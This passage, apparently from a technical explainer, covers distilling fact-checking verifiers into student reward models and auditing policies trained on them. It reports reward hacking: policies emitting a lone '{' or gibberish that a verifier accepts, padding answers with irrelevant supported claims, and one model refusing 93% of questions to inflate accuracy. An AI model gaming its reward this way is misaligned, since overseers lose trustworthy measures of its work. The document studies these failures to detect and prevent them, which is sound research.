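The developer trains two students on the same labels, one from the policy's base model and one from another family. Both then judge errors by the policy and errors by a model from the second family. These blind-spot rates are invented:

| | Errors by the policy (family A) | Errors by a model from family B |
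|---|---|---|
| Student from family A | 30% | 40% |
| Student from family B | 10% | 30% |

On its own, the first row suggests that student A has no bias towards its relative, since it accepts fewer of the policy's errors than of the other model's. But student B is the better checker overall, and model B's errors may be harder to catch. Both of those effects cancel in the ratio

√[(odds of A on A × odds of B on B) / (odds of A on B × odds of B on A)]

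which comes to √[(0.43 × 0.43)/(0.67 × 0.11)], or about 1.6. A value of 1 would mean that neither student favors its relative. The square root gives the average effect per student, because each of them judges one relative.

The second student also needs to be about as capable as the first. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 models and found that replacing Llama 3 with the best alternative of similar size improved performance by 3% to 14%. Fine-tuning the base model before reward training also matters. A reward model built on plain Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9 on the original RewardBench, and one built on its fine-tuned Tulu version scored 84.2. The two students should therefore start from the same stage of training, or the swap will mostly compare a strong base with a weak one.

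#### Hold out the policy's family

One test of independence is to train two students on the same number of labeled outputs. The first student's data comes from several models, including the policy, and the second's leaves out the policy's whole model family. If the second student accepts many more of the policy's errors, the first was relying on familiarity with the policy's outputs, and it may get worse as the policy changes.

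Leaving out the family's answers isn't enough if other models answered the same prompts, because the student can still learn the facts from the labels on those answers. *Grounding Probes* therefore kept the test prompts out of training altogether. It also measured the effect of changing the mix of the remaining examples, to avoid confusing it with the effect of leaving out one model's answers.

#### Use facts newer than the weights

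The last set of claims is about events that happened after the developer collected the labels and after the training data of both the policy and the student ends. Each true claim is paired with a false version, such as the same sentence with a different date. A closed-book student can judge these claims only by plausibility, so it should score close to chance. An evidence-reading student should do about as well as it does on older claims. If it does much worse, it was judging the older claims partly from memory, and swapping the evidence can confirm that.

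*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has the nearest published measurement. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although some of the answers may have been in their training data. These correlations are hard to interpret because models that know nothing can also make the same errors, as when two models answer 50% to every question. Accuracy on the twin claims is therefore more informative than correlation.

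Errors on facts that have changed are worth counting separately. A model whose training data ends before a champion loses the title will keep naming that champion, and so will a student built on any other company's model with the same training cutoff. Swapping the student's base model wouldn't reveal this error, because both students would accept the outdated answer. A student that reads current search results can catch it, provided that it relies on those results when they contradict what it learned in training.

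## Training the policy on the distilled reward and auditing it

A distilled reward model can pass every test before training and still fail once training starts, because training favors answers that the model overrates. Suppose 1% of the policy's answers wrongly get a top score from the reward model. A batch of 64 answers contains at least one such answer with probability 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%. Training then makes these answers more likely. If each update multiplies their odds by 1.05, their share grows from 1% to 10% in 50 steps and to 50% in 94. The result is *over-optimization*, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

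Much rarer errors can start the same process. KLCF's runs had about 400 steps of 512 answers, or over 200,000 answers. A trick that appears in one answer in 10,000 would turn up about 20 times in such a run, but there is an 82% chance that a test set of 2,000 answers would contain no examples of it.

The outcome also depends on what share of the accepted answers are wrong when training starts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* simulated training on a simple one-step choice. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Accepted errors influence each update in proportion to their share, so training tends to favor them more when they are more common.

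### Early scaling laws and newer measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the first systematic measurements. They treated one large "gold" reward model as the truth, trained smaller "proxy" models on its labels, and optimized against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold model's role was much like that of a tool verifier in distillation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The gold score R followed

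Picking the best of n answers: R = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. Both curves rise and then fall, and the second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the policy close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. Larger policies over-optimized about as much as smaller ones.

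*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) updated this work with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in its results. But a developer can't learn from either study where the peak will be for a particular student.

One way to look for trouble before training is to have the reward model select from more and more answers. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had many verifiers pick one solution from 32, 64 or 128 on the math benchmark MATH500. Going from 32 to 128 solutions raised the accuracy of the picks from 73.8% to 79.0% with their own verifier, a 4-billion-parameter model that can run Python. Accuracy barely changed with a 70-billion-parameter reward model (54.6% to 55.4%) and fell with a weaker one, EurusPRM-Stage1 (38.8% to 33.8%). Tools weren't essential,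 though, since one 7-billion-parameter reward model improved from 65.2% to 70.2% without them.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a math policy with a two-part verifier. Rules compared each answer with the known solution, and a small language model reconsidered the answers that the rules rejected. Fine-tuning this model on verification improved its accuracy on a fixed test set but made it a worse reward:

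| Model that rechecks rejected answers | Precision | Recall | Fooled by a reassuring preamble | Policy's best average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 21.7% | 57.3 |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% | 55.6 |

After about 450 training steps, the policy began answering with a lone "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the fine-tuned model accepted. Its reward surged while its real accuracy fell. The researchers caught this by sampling 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and having GPT-4o score the policy's answers. GPT-4o's labels had agreed closely with people's in an earlier check.

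Another fine-tuned verifier, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. When Huang and colleagues used it as the reward, the average score stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They suggest that written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate. xVerify also differs in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a similar result, in which reward models that reason before judging did better on validation data, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when a policy trained on them. Both findings favor a student that answers with a single token.

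### The mistakes that do the most damage

A student's overall error rate doesn't show whether the policy can exploit that student. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), randomly reversing 10% of verdicts on school math problems did no measurable harm, because right answers still earned the reward 90% of the time and wrong ones only 10%. When the reward checked only the answer's format, the policy got the format right 97% of the time but kept only 30% of the possible improvement in one run and 16% in another.

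In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared more kinds of mistake on a task where software can calculate the true score exactly. A program allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a 4-billion-parameter policy explains which features decided the outcome. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so software can work out the correct explanation for each. The policy's true score was 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

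| Reward during training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Exact score for a version of the program missing one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Random mistakes on 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random mistakes on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Correct decision, whatever the explanation | 0.714 |
| Enough features to explain the decision, no penalty for extras | 0.667, 0.639 |

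The last reward did the most harm because the policy could earn it by listing nearly everything. In the first run, the reward model's average score reached 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell to 0.667. The reward for a correct decision failed for a different reason. Almost every answer soon earned full marks, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Random mistakes on 15% of features affected about 80% of explanations, which may be why they did more harm than reversing 10% of verdicts did in the math experiment.

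For the same amount of ranking error reaching the policy, verifiers that mostly overrated answers did 2.3 times as much damage as those that mostly underrated them. The size of the damage didn't replicate. Compared with the exact reward, the last reward in the table lowered the true score by 0.22 points in the original experiments and by between 0.02 and 0.10 points in each of ten later runs. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend that developers lean towards strictness when they have to choose.

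That advice is relevant to VeriFastScore, which errs mainly by accepting unsupported claims, so a policy trained on it can learn to write more of them. Wrongly rejecting true claims also does harm, mostly by discouraging the policy from making useful claims.

### A larger reward model

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee et al., 2025) trained reward models on human preferences, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. With the largest, answer lengths were much more stable, and the policy scored about 3% higher on AIME 2025, a math contest. Results on code differed by less than 1%. Scores on the RewardBench test only roughly predicted which reward model would work best.

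Changes to the training method can partly make up for a small reward model. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, training stayed stable for only 350 steps, even with a KL penalty. Averaging the loss within each answer, so that long answers didn't dominate, extended this to 550 steps, and limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 extended it to 950. This last change also raised the raw score on ArenaHard, a test of helpfulness, but the score corrected for style fell from 46.6 to 45.8, and the AIME 2025 score fell from 53.2 to 51.2. The extra steps seem to have improved the style of the answers more than their content. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these measures.

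A larger student may lose the time that distillation was meant to save. If the running time of VeriFastScore's model grew in proportion to its size, a version ten times as large would take about 108 seconds per answer, including the search, slightly longer than VeriScore. More GPUs would reduce the time per answer but not the cost. Closed-book students skip the search, so they can be larger before they become as slow as the verifier.

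### Designing the audit

Rewards and training logs can't show which accepted answers are wrong, so a developer has to keep running the tool verifier during training. A basic audit takes 400 recent prompts at random, picks one answer to each, and compares the student's saved score with the tool's verdict. If the two disagree on a share p of n answers, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

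With 400 audited answers and 10% disagreement, the standard error of the disagreement rate is 1.5 percentage points. The last column below gives the chance that an audit contains no example of an exploit that appears in one answer in 200.

| Answers audited | Standard error at 10% disagreement | 95% interval | Chance of missing the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 4% to 16% | 61% |
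| 400 | 1.5 points | 7% to 13% | 13% |
| 1,600 | 0.75 points | 8.5% to 11.5% | 0.03% |

If each answer contains 20 claims, 400 answers supply 8,000 verdicts. But if verdicts within the same answer have a correlation of 0.1, the 8,000 carry only about as much information as 2,760 independent ones.

Developers should separately count cases where the student accepts an answer and the tool rejects it, since those are the ones a policy can exploit. They should also audit some of the highest-scoring answers, just as researchers re-simulate the molecules a surrogate ranks highest. They should tally these answers separately, because adding them to the random sample would distort the overall rate.

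Auditing several answers to each prompt tests how well the student ranks them, which auditing single answers can't do. Auditing 100 groups of four takes the same number of tool verdicts as 400 single answers and gives 600 pairs to compare. The developer can then calculate how often the student prefers the answer that the tool rates lower, which Arunkumar and colleagues call the *selection error*. They found that the selection error before training, together with whether the verifier tended to overrate or underrate answers, helped predict which rewards would fail and how.

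Audits need to start early and continue throughout training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a legal reasoning model, the reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45 of 476. Over the same steps, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. KL divergence was still only 0.007, so the policy had hardly moved by that measure. By the end, accuracy on a larger set had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The policy that Huang and colleagues trained began to misbehave only after about 450 steps, so an early audit would have missed the problem.

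Auditing 400 answers every 25 steps would cover 3% of the answers in a run like KLCF's. Li and colleagues measured 10.9 seconds per answer for VeriScore with parallel requests, and at that speed each audit would take about 73 minutes. Training can continue during the audit if the developer saves checkpoints.

### A stopping rule

A bad audit result is harder to explain away if the rule for judging it was chosen before training. Suppose 1,600 audits of the starting policy show 10% disagreement. The difference between that rate and the rate in 400 later audits has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a rise of more than two standard errors means a disagreement rate above 13.4%.

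Stopping at the first such result would cause too many false alarms. Even if nothing had changed, a run with 16 audits would have roughly a 30% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Requiring two high results in a row cuts that chance to about 2%. If disagreement rose to 15%, two successive audits would both exceed the limit about two thirds of the time, and at 20% they nearly always would.

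Disagreement can stay level while the policy stops improving, so the rule needs a second condition. A developer might pause when the average score given by the student has risen over three audits but the average given by the tool has not. Training would then naturally resume from the checkpoint with the highest audited score. Some of that checkpoint's lead will be luck, because it is the best of several noisy results, so the developer should run a fresh audit before relying on it.

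### Correcting the average with a few audits

The student scores thousands of answers cheaply but may be biased. The tool's verdicts cost more, and there are only a few hundred of them. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two. Let g be the student's score for an answer and Z the tool's. With L audited answers and U others, the formula, as given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), is

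estimate = λ × (average g over the U unaudited answers) + (average of Z − λg over the L audited answers)

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the student. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the student is biased.

Suppose the student's scores average 0.90 on 20,000 unaudited answers. On 400 audited answers, the student's scores average 0.89 and the tool's average 0.79. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.90 + (0.79 − 0.89) = 0.80.

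Combining the student's scores with the tool's reduces the margin of error. Suppose the tool's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the student's have one of 0.20, and the correlation between them is 0.80, as it was for VeriScore and VeriFastScore. The differences between the two scores then have a standard deviation of 0.15. The combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.0076, compared with 0.0125 for the 400 tool scores alone. Matching that precision with the tool alone would take about 1,070 audits.

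With a well-chosen λ and many unaudited answers, the variance falls to about 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the student's scores and the tool's. That is 36% at ρ = 0.80 and 70% at ρ = 0.55. Over-optimization tends to lower ρ, so the method reduces variance least when the student has become unreliable, though the estimate stays unbiased.

This corrects the developer's estimate of progress but not the policy's training. Subtracting 0.10 from every answer's reward has no effect when training compares answers within a group. A developer could instead correct audited answers individually, replacing the reward g with g + (Z − g)/a, where a is the share audited. On average this equals the tool's reward, but at 5% auditing, an audited answer that the student scores 0.9 and the tool scores 0.6 would receive 0.9 − 0.3/0.05, or −5.1. Rewards this erratic would probably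 hurt training more than the correction helps it.

### Responding to drift

When disagreement rises, a developer can send more cases to the tool, retrain the student, or let the tool's verdicts influence the policy directly.

The tool needs to check some of the answers that a distilled fact-checker scores highly, as well as those it is uncertain about. The fact-checker's most harmful mistakes are false claims that it accepts with high confidence, often because its base model makes the same error, and an uncertainty threshold would never send those to the tool. The two-part verifier that Huang and colleagues built could successfully recheck only rejected answers, adding 25.7% to training time, because its rules were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer.

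The developer should also send all the answers to a prompt to the same scorer, either the student or the tool. If the student's scores average 0.1 higher than the tool's, an answer scored by the tool loses about 0.1 relative to answers in its group scored by the student. The policy could then gain reward by writing answers that the student scores with high confidence, because those answers avoid the tool.

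Retraining the student on the policy's current answers addresses the cause more directly, and the audits already provide labels for this. Sixteen audits of 400 answers each give 6,400 labeled answers, while VeriFastScore was trained on about 9,000. The developer must keep some of the labeled answers out of training to test the new student, and must measure a new baseline for the stopping rule. Retraining worked well for Eberhard and colleagues' simulator surrogates. For models of human preferences, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites evidence that repeated retraining slows over-optimization, though each round helps less.

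Moonshot AI reportedly trained Kimi K2 with a critic that keeps learning during training. According to Kimi, the model acts as its own critic on open-ended tasks, such as writing research reports. The developers keep updating the critic using the policy's latest answers to tasks with checkable rewards, such as math and competition coding. In the summary *Kimi K2*, aakashkumarnain adds that the critic first learned from preference data and ranks pairs of answers against written criteria.

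This keeps correcting the critic with outside checks, but only on tasks that have them. Getting better at judging math may not help it detect a false date in a report. A developer with a search-based verifier can relabel the reports directly, without relying on that transfer. The same model also writes and judges, a setup that went wrong in Dash and colleagues' experiments until they added judgments with known answers.

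Combining the student's reward with the tool's on every answer, as Shum and colleagues did with SWE-RM, saves no work. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* tested a cheaper combination that audits only some accepted answers. Let g be the direction in which training on the reward would move the policy, and h the direction that would make the audited errors more likely. The method adds

u = −λ(h − (g·h/|g|²)g)

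to each update. This pushes against the errors, after removing any part of the push that would slow the rise in accepted answers.

The test trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers raised correctness to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% from auditing all of them. The result is encouraging, but the task had one obvious shortcut and the audits were always right. A search-based verifier can steer the policy away only from errors it detects.

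For most factuality runs, it makes sense to retrain on the audited answers first, because they are already labeled. If disagreement returns after each round, the developer can switch to the tool for the last part of training.

### When the tool verifier is at fault

Disagreement between the student and the tool doesn't reveal which of them is wrong. People with access to sources have to check some of the claims:

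| Student | Tool | People | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Rejects | False | The student |
| Accepts | Rejects | True | The tool, before anyone retrains the student on its verdict |
| Accepts | Accepts | False | The tool, and then the student |
| Accepts | Accepts | True but irrelevant | The reward formula |
| Rejects | Accepts | True | The student |
| Rejects | Rejects | True | The tool, and then the student |

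An audit against the tool can miss a lot, as Amatya, Setty and colleagues showed in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026). They tried to reproduce five methods for making language models more factual: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and FactGRPO (their name for the search-based method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues). They could not fully reproduce any of the five. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested the resulting models the same way, none clearly beat the original model overall.

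The reward barely moved in the FactGRPO reproduction. The reproduction's results don't refute the published ones, because it ran for 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and trained only a small set of added weights. It provides better evidence about what the reward measures than about whether the published results hold.

When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO policy generated a disclaimer that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. The factual part of its reward was 0.93, which is what 14 supported claims out of 14 would score under F/(T + 1). The original model's average biography had 12 supported claims out of about 28, which would score 0.42. The policy was trained without the relevance term that Chen and colleagues had added to prevent such padding, but the full reward had the same weakness. The relevance term could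 contribute at most 0.1, so reward still rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims.

Such claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. That figure shows the reward gives credit for padding, but not that training caused the padding, because the rate ranged from about 36% to 46% across all the methods that wrote full-length answers. The 36% may also be too high, because when two of the researchers checked a sample of claims, they confirmed only 55% of those the automatic filter had labeled irrelevant.

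No student was involved in FactGRPO's reward, so the problem lay in the verifier and the formula. A student that copied the verifier perfectly would have inherited it, and every audit against the verifier would have shown perfect agreement. Amatya and colleagues used several checks that can expose such faults:

- **Relevance:** They asked whether each supported claim answered the prompt. Leaving out those that didn't lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more varied questions.
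- **Other evidence:** Checking the original model's biographies against Wikipedia instead of web results cut precision from 35% to 14%. It also moved FactGRPO from slightly below the original model to above it. Wikipedia omits many true facts, so the change in ranking matters more than the drop.
- **Another judge:** Regrading short answers with a different language model changed up to a third of the labels on the TruthfulQA benchmark, but the large losses by FactGRPO and FAITH remained.
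- **Counts and refusals:** KnowRL's published model raised its accuracy on attempted questions from 2.0% to 5.7%. It did so by refusing 93% of them, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500.

They also ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims less than half the time, so a student can't be expected to match VeriScore's output more closely than a second run of VeriScore would.

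In the most informative check, two of the researchers labeled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If those rates held for the original model's biographies, about 62% of the claims would be supported, rather than VeriScore's 43%. This estimate is rough because the sample covered several models and two kinds of question, but it suggests that a student distilled from VeriScore would learn to reject many claims that the evidence supports.

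A developer can correct for this with the same prediction-powered formula, using human labels as Z and the tool's verdicts as g. A few hundred human labels would then correct the average of several thousand tool verdicts, just as the tool's verdicts correct the student's average.
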